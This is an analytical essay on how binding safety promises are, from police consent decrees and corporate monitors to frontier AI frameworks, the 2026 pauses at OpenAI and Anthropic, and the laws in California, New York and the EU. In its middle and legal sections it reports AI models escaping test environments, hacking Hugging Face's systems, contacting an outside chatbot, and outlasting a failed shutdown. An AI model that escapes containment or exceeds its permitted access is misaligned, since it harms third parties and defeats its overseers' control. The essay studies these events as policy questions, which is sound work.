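Nine days after the memos, the department asked judges to dismiss its cases against the police forces of Louisville and Minneapolis. Both cities had agreed to consent decrees after police killed Breonna Taylor and George Floyd in 2020. The department argued in *The U.S. Department of Justice's Civil Rights Division Dismisses Biden-Era Police Investigations* that the decrees lacked a proper factual basis, could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and would have taken control of policing from local communities. It also closed six other investigations.

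The Daily Herald reported that no judge had yet formally adopted the Louisville or Minneapolis decree. The previous administration had filed both cases in its last weeks in office, after losing the 2024 election. More than a dozen police decrees were already in force elsewhere, and the department would have to convince a judge to end those, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements*. A judge's approval therefore gave the older agreements some protection from a change of government that the two newer ones lacked.

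Earlier police agreements provide the best evidence on whether reforms outlast supervision. Chanin examined three cities where the Justice Department had found a pattern of excessive force. To leave federal oversight, a police force typically had to comply with 95% of each requirement for at least two years.

| City | Oversight | Complaints | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1997–2002 | 556 allegations a year under the decree, 822 a year in the six years after (up 48%) | 1,033 incidents a year in 2003–2005, 1,427 in 2006–2012 |
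| Washington, DC | 2001–2008 | 771 allegations in 2007, 1,259 in 2009 | More than doubled from 2005 to 2007, then fell sharply |
| Cincinnati | 2002–2007 | Excessive-force allegations 36% lower in 2012 than in 2006 | Down 46% from 2002 to 2012 |

Researchers who returned to Pittsburgh about a year after the decree ended found the city's police reforms still in place. The police chief who had carried them out left in January 2006, when a new mayor took office. The use of force then rose by 38%, which an inspection soon after the decree ended would have missed.

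Washington is harder to judge. Its monitor, Michael Bromwich, who later monitored Apple, described the reforms in his final report as "now embedded in the Department's internal policies and practices". Complaints then jumped, and more than 90 officers were arrested between 2009 and 2012, but lawsuits over the use of force continued to decline, except for those about protests.

Cincinnati's gains lasted. Its police had also signed a private settlement with community groups and the officers' union, and the reforms had created a permanent body to investigate complaints. The settlement and the complaints body may have kept pressure on the police after the federal government left, but one city is too little evidence to conclude that they are why the gains lasted.

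Chanin draws no causal conclusions. Complaints in Pittsburgh and Washington were already rising under oversight, so some of the later increase may have continued that trend. Easier complaint procedures can also raise the count. Only 11 of the 24 places under federal reform had met their terms, and only these three shared their data. If forces with bad results were less willing to share them, the sample makes the reforms look more durable than they were. In a broader review, the policing scholar Samuel Walker similarly found that decrees had generally achieved significant reforms, some of which later eroded.

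These results resemble the rebound in corporate violations after monitors leave, but the comparison between police forces and companies is imperfect. A police force makes no profit from breaking the rules and has no competitors who might gain if it obeys them. A chief executive can also change a company's procedures faster than a police chief who faces a strong union and supervises officers who work mostly unobserved.

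Police forces remain easier to observe than companies, though, because residents complain, local reporters investigate, and review boards publish figures. When a monitor leaves a company, often nobody outside has comparable information, so corporate reforms could fade with fewer people noticing.

### Terms that make lapse harder

Police agreements tie release to results, which removes much of the reward for waiting. Under such a term, a company that stalled in the example above would still face an expected $8 million a year until it reformed. But the choice of results matters. Pittsburgh and Washington both passed, but Chanin criticises monitors for checking procedures, such as whether officers completed reports, rather than setting goals for outcomes, such as how often they used force.

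Oakland's police force spent 23 years under a court settlement with private plaintiffs, longer than any other American force. In May 2026 its monitor found for the first time that it had met all 51 required reforms. By September it had fallen short of one, which required it to complete 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. The judge, William Orrick, had to decide how long the force needed to keep meeting the standards. Some civil rights groups asked for at least another year of oversight, but he released the force despite the lapse, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not object, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026).

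An agreement can also provide for a longer term after a breach. The 20-year term of an FTC order usually restarts if the government sues the company for a violation. A stricter clause would pause the term whenever a required report was late, without anyone having to act. Under such a clause, the decade in which AEG filed no wage reports in Los Angeles would not have counted towards the agreement's term.

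A second enforcer can keep a commitment binding if the first one withdraws. A judge dismissed the federal case against Minneapolis the week after the department's request, but the city remained bound by a separate agreement with the state of Minnesota. The city also asked the monitor of both agreements to keep checking the federal reforms, the Sahan Journal (2025) reported. Louisville had no such state agreement, so residents had only a pledge from the mayor, who said that the reforms would go on without the decree, according to Louisville Public Media's *Louisville consent decree* (2025).

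Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in 2023 to sanctions and money-laundering violations. It paid $4.3 billion and accepted two monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department and the other to the Treasury. By September 2025 it was negotiating to drop the Justice Department monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025).

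Early in 2026 journalists reported that more than $1 billion had moved through Binance to accounts linked to Iran. Binance denied any sanctions violations. Unchained's *Treasury privately demands Binance comply with 2023 monitoring program* reports that the Treasury then pressed the company to comply with the programme and asked for records and employee interviews. The Treasury, the second enforcer, was still active while the first was discussing an exit. But both answer to the same president, so a state or a private group with its own right to sue would offer more protection.

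Notice before any change gives outsiders time to object. Glencore's monitorship ended on the day its end was announced. A term requiring 90 days' public notice, with the reasons for the change and the old and new wording side by side, would have placed little burden on prosecutors or Google. Notice doesn't let anyone block the change, but it can briefly revive public attention before the change takes effect.

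Oversight can also end gradually. When the Los Angeles police decree ended in 2009, the court kept its authority over the unfinished reforms. Chanin suggests periodic inspections after an agreement ends, which might have caught Pittsburgh's decline.

### When an order should end

Terms like these can keep an order in force after it has stopped doing any good. In September 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the dismissal of more than 50 school desegregation cases from the 1960s and 1970s. It argued that the decrees no longer reflected "the reality of those classrooms" and that districts could spend the money on pupils instead. But a decree's age doesn't prove that it is no longer needed. Chanin cites research that found segregation in American schools had increased over about two decades, and some scholars blame the limits on judges' power to keep supervising schools.

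Old orders can also distort competition. After the Supreme Court ruled against the big Hollywood studios in 1948, antitrust decrees required five of them to split from their cinemas. The decrees never bound Disney, which was not a defendant, even after it became one of the largest studios. In 2020 a judge ended the decrees because the film business had changed, but kept some restrictions for two more years to let cinemas adjust. A technology company could face the same problem much sooner, since its products and rivals change faster.

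The Hollywood decrees had no end date, so they lasted until someone asked a judge to end them. A scheduled review, perhaps every five years, would make the parties consider earlier whether each duty was still needed. The company could argue that a duty had become useless, and the people protected by that duty could respond. If the company had to prove its case, the duty would stay in force if nobody pursued the dispute.

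## What frontier AI companies have promised, and how the promises have changed

A frontier AI company can rewrite its safety framework without anyone else's consent, as Google did with its privacy policy. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. But these frameworks contain the most specific promises the companies have made, and in August 2026 one framework helped slow work on a major new model.

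### How a safety framework works

In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed that AI companies adopt safety policies based on what their models can do. Under such a policy, a company names a dangerous ability in advance (the capability threshold), tests its models for it, and decides which safeguards a model with that ability must have. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies, including Google DeepMind's.

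| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.0, as of December 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research |
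| Tests | Automated tests, then expert studies if needed | Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | Tests that feed into regular risk reports |
| Safeguards | Before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security and release measures for each threshold | Whatever the company can argue keeps the risk low |
| Holding back | No release at High, and no further development at Critical, without safeguards | Conditions for halting both release and development | Only if its leaders make two judgements, described below |

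OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

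OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a set score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because attackers may get around the refusals. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask experts to investigate further. The group then judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

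The company therefore decides almost every question itself. The advisory group relies partly on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard with no numerical threshold. In its 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the document clearer than its predecessor but not "much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Facebook's managers had similar freedom when they wrote the criteria for their own privacy assessments.

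The thresholds are still more useful than the loose wording of the 2023 White House commitments, because an outsider can ask whether a model is High or Critical, and the company has to answer or visibly avoid the question.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's April 2025 revision attracted attention for the releases it allowed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards.

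Under a new clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60% (these figures are invented). OpenAI could lower its own standard to 70%, arguing that attackers will use the rival's model anyway. Other companies with the same clause could also lower theirs. Each would still have stronger safeguards than the rival, but the rival's release would have lowered the standard for all of them.

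The duty to announce the change is the best part of the clause because it would give employees, reporters and officials a chance to object. Google's users did not have that chance in 2016. OpenAI did not rely on the clause for the model it held back in August 2026. It said that model met the ordinary standard.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy made a stronger promise. Its safety levels required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic had therefore committed in advance to stopping, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

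Version 3.0 removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Its main sections instead cover recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, and "Risk Reports" that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The policy still includes a conditional pause, but Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) notes that it applies only if, roughly, the company's leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race to build advanced AI and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

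One reason Anthropic gave for narrowing its safety pledge was that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

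If the old promise had been part of a consent decree, Anthropic's point about the science might have persuaded a judge to change it, since nobody in 2023 could know how hard it would be to measure these risks. Competition is a weaker reason, because Anthropic already had well-funded rivals when it made the promise.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports that description. It relies on claims such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) An outsider can dispute such a claim, but it is much harder to show that the company has broken a promise. The report also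 lists changes that Anthropic had made since its previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

The new policy is better in other respects. It provides for outside review of the risk reports, and Anthropic (2026) also publishes a marked-up copy of each revision. Outsiders can also track some of the goals in the roadmap. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method of breaking its defences against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing the method with bounties it had run between April and September. However, Anthropic judged its own success and can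 modify any goal in the roadmap.

### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades nine AI companies. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

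Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They worked mostly from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and none of the three had answered the survey.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls. Low grades may also partly reflect companies' silence, as low scores did in the study of the White House commitments.

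The finding about weakened pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The documents clearly support it for Anthropic. OpenAI's clause on rivals fits the description, although its 2025 framework still contains a promise to halt. The case is less clear for Google DeepMind and Meta. METR's December 2025 comparison listed conditions for halting development at both, so they must either have changed their policies in 2026 or have loosened the conditions earlier without removing them.

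### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

A month after the index appeared, OpenAI slowed down. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had been rated above High for cybersecurity.

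| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused all Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold, and said it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

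OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to its research from the pauses, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought the pauses might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

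OpenAI kept this commitment, at least in its main purpose, although no contract or court order required it to. It tested for an ability it had named in advance, told the public the day after it reached its conclusion, and delayed valuable work until it had stronger safeguards.

However, OpenAI did not follow the framework exactly. The framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and continued the rest. It could argue that it specified the safeguards when it listed those rules on 7 August, and that the duty to halt therefore ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, it was still rewriting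 the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not seem to have published a replacement since.

The framework also set no standard for how good the safeguards had to be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking in tests designed to get around its defences, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other layers of protection to catch some of the remaining 8.5%. But if Astra had refused only 80%, neither OpenAI nor anyone else could have used the framework to judge whether that was enough.

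The delays also had causes other than the framework. OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, and reporters and officials were following the company closely. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In the model's terms, R was unusually high. The episode shows that a pledge can work while people are watching, but it is little evidence of what a company would do in a year with little public attention.

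A second pause soon followed. On 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In August OpenAI had said that, for the most serious alerts, it expected its teams to stop a run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI disclosed the failure itself and suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes.

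In August, four days before OpenAI described its pauses, Anthropic said that its own models did not require one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, the company's policy page still listed the July version as current, so Anthropic does not seem to have written the pause into its policy, which means it can resume releases at any time without breaking a promise.

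OpenAI's promise to halt may be equally hard to enforce. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI designates it as its official framework under California law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### Does holding back alone reduce risk?

The companies can reasonably argue that they need to be able to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before anyone had built models with the abilities in question, and some thresholds proved difficult to measure. A company that finds that a test is misleading should replace it. A strict rule can also force a company to work on a minor danger because the document names it, and neglect a newer one. OpenAI's monitoring before July, for example, focused on the work it considered riskiest and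 did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

The argument about rivals is more controversial. Suppose that in a hypothetical market, a careful company serves 60% of users and a careless one serves 40%. Each percentage point of users creates one unit of risk at the careful company and five at the careless one.

| Situation | Careful company | Careless company | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
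| Both sell their models | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 260 |
| The careful one withdraws, and 6 points of users switch | 0 | 46 × 5 = 230 | 230 |
| The careful one withdraws, and 30 points of users switch | 0 | 70 × 5 = 350 | 350 |
| Both withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, withdrawing alone makes the world safer only if less than a fifth of the careful company's customers (12% of all users) move to its rival. Anthropic's fear is therefore plausible when customers can easily switch, and the companies reasonably argue that everyone would gain more if they all stopped together.

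But the example covers only the danger from users. Many of the 2026 incidents happened inside the companies, during training and testing. A company that stops testing a dangerous model in an insecure environment removes that danger immediately, whatever its rivals do. The argument about rivals is therefore a better reason for releasing a model than for continuing to train one that the company can't contain. A pause can also influence competitors. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said OpenAI's pause could serve as a guide for others.

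A company could keep a firm promise and still respond to new evidence. It could promise 90 days' notice before weakening a threshold, or let an outside panel decide whether the evidence justified the change. It could also promise to pause if its rivals did the same and an independent body confirmed that they had. By the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments to help with this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for the companies to act jointly and for governments to change their incentives and monitor them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down also take a legal risk, and TechSpot reported that calls to do so had already helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit.

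### Seoul, Washington and Paris

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) made safety frameworks a joint pledge. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025. They promised to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris that February, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

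Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver published their policies well before the deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others did so in the last days before the summit or as it opened. xAI produced only a draft, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August 2025. That December, ten months after the summit deadline, METR counted only 12 published policies, so 8 of the 20 signatories had apparently published nothing. The fixed date and public event seem to have persuaded most of the companies that were going to comply, but to have had little effect on the others once the summit was over.

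Some of the published policies also left out some of what the companies had promised in Seoul. In METR's count, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy had neither. All twelve covered how the company would update the policy. METR made this count before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which Anthropic had signed.

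The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, followed on 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. These layers resemble parts of Facebook's 2020 privacy order with the FTC, but the accord lacks the order's means of enforcement.

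| | White House accord, 2026 | Facebook's order, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking other systems | Review the privacy risks of every new product |
| Internal checking | A team confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Compliance officers certify the programme every quarter |
| Outside auditor | Assesses whether the controls work | Assesses the programme and reports to the FTC, which can reject the choice of assessor |
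| Independent board committee | Receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems | Oversees the programme and meets the assessor without management |
| After a breach | No penalty announced | Civil penalties |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the FTC, which has the most experience enforcing companies' public promises.

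The chief executives of Meta and Anthropic described the accord as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it a positive step in many ways but thought it left important questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs a technology research centre at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

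The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord mentions that laws might eventually adopt its measures. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators more access, which fits the third layer, though not necessarily because of the accord. The four layers would be easy to check, and a missing auditor would be obvious, if each company published the name of its auditor, the members of its board committee and the date of its first audit.

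On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the agreement set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The promise to share warnings is more useful because a company can tell it was broken if it learns of another signatory's serious incident from the news, whereas a company that refuses outside testing can always say that testing was not appropriate.

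## The law behind frontier AI commitments

The White House accord and the Paris Call give nobody the right to sue a company that breaks them. But since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies most of its duties to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that built an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside the law. From 2027 a state department must advise every year on whether to update these definitions.

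A covered company must publish a framework and comply with it. It must explain in the framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and manages the models it uses only internally. A catastrophe here is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments its framework requires.

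The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

A company can also weaken its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is more than Google had to do in 2016, but the company can still explain the change after making it.

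The duty covers only the document a company designates as its framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause, which therefore probably didn't change its duties under SB 53. OpenAI similarly separates its legal framework from its Preparedness Framework.

Only the attorney general can sue over a broken framework, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In the model above, keeping a promise costs $10 million a year, so a company would still save money by breaking it even if it were certain to pay a single $1 million fine. Whether the law deters violations therefore depends largely on how a court counts them.

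Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But legislators limited some types of incident to cases of actual harm. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. If an escaped model breaks into another company's servers, its developer may not have to report it, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check what a company has reported.

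The law also forbids retaliation against employees who work on these risks and warn the authorities about them. Those employees can sue over retaliation themselves, according to the law firm Steptoe. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed.

### Alleged breaches in 2026

The Midas Project seems to have made the first public accusation under SB 53, in February 2026. OpenAI had given its model GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that a High rating alone did not require those safeguards. But it also called its own wording "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. After the Hugging Face break-in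 in July, some experts raised similar doubts about the models OpenAI was using internally (Fortune, 2026).

The September 2026 accusation is easier to judge. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it will assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and place it in one of three tiers for each. Forlini found no tiers in OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had instead rated these models under its Preparedness Framework, which does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

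OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but it would then have to explain why it left them out of the summaries that SB 53 requires. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier. No court seems to have ruled on either accusation.

### The Hugging Face lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

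The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 could still matter to the case, because unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies.

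The case also relies on a claim of deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models in secure environments with constant oversight, when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

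The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned the company on 4 August that several states' attorneys general intended "to take decisive action". Bonta announced a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, whereas the FTC took almost four years over Illuminate Education. But the break-in was front-page news, so this case doesn't show how officials would treat a less publicized breach. If the case settles through a consent decree, a court could enforce OpenAI's promises about testing through contempt for as long as the decree lasted.

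### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026. The frameworks and transparency reports the law requires are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is the enforcer, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Members of the public will be able to report incidents to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write rules as broad. The department could use that power to make vague duties more precise, and its staff would still have that job after public interest faded.

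In the European Union, the law sets the duty and companies can commit to a way of meeting it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must find another way to show it. Meta refused to sign that month but still has to obey the Act.

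The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment seems to have left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission does not seem to have fined anyone under these powers yet.

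| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

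The information on New York's fines comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which predates the final amendments. According to the same source, the Act gives private parties no right to sue.

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would save $10 million a year by ignoring a safety duty. A single fine in either state would be less than those savings. The largest European fine would be $600 million, so complying would be cheaper if the company saw more than a 1.7% chance of paying that fine.

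### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that are closer to a negotiated settlement than any other frontier AI commitment. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It needed both attorneys general not to object, because it began as a non-profit and attorneys general supervise the assets of charities.

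OpenAI's first recapitalization plan would have removed the non-profit from oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition that criticised the plan, noted that the plan gave the non-profit no explicit role in AI safety. After more than a year of review, OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in control. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main terms.

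| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control | The non-profit appoints and can remove the company's directors, as long as it holds a special class of shares |
| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| Stopping a release | The non-profit's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
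| Notice | 21 days before the non-profit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its shares or a move out of California |
| Access | Senior managers are available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and some of the non-profit's directors twice a year |
| Disputes | The Superior Court in San Francisco |
| Duration | No end date; both sides must agree in writing to end it |

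Several of these terms address weaknesses in older agreements. OpenAI can't escape the agreement by waiting for it to expire, and can't rewrite it alone. The attorney general learns of the most important changes before they happen, and can hire experts at the non-profit's expense to review them. The chair of the safety committee receives all the information the company's directors receive, but can't be a director. Delaware obtained similar promises, so there are two enforcers, and neither answers to the president. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said that her office would monitor the company every quarter, and told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to.

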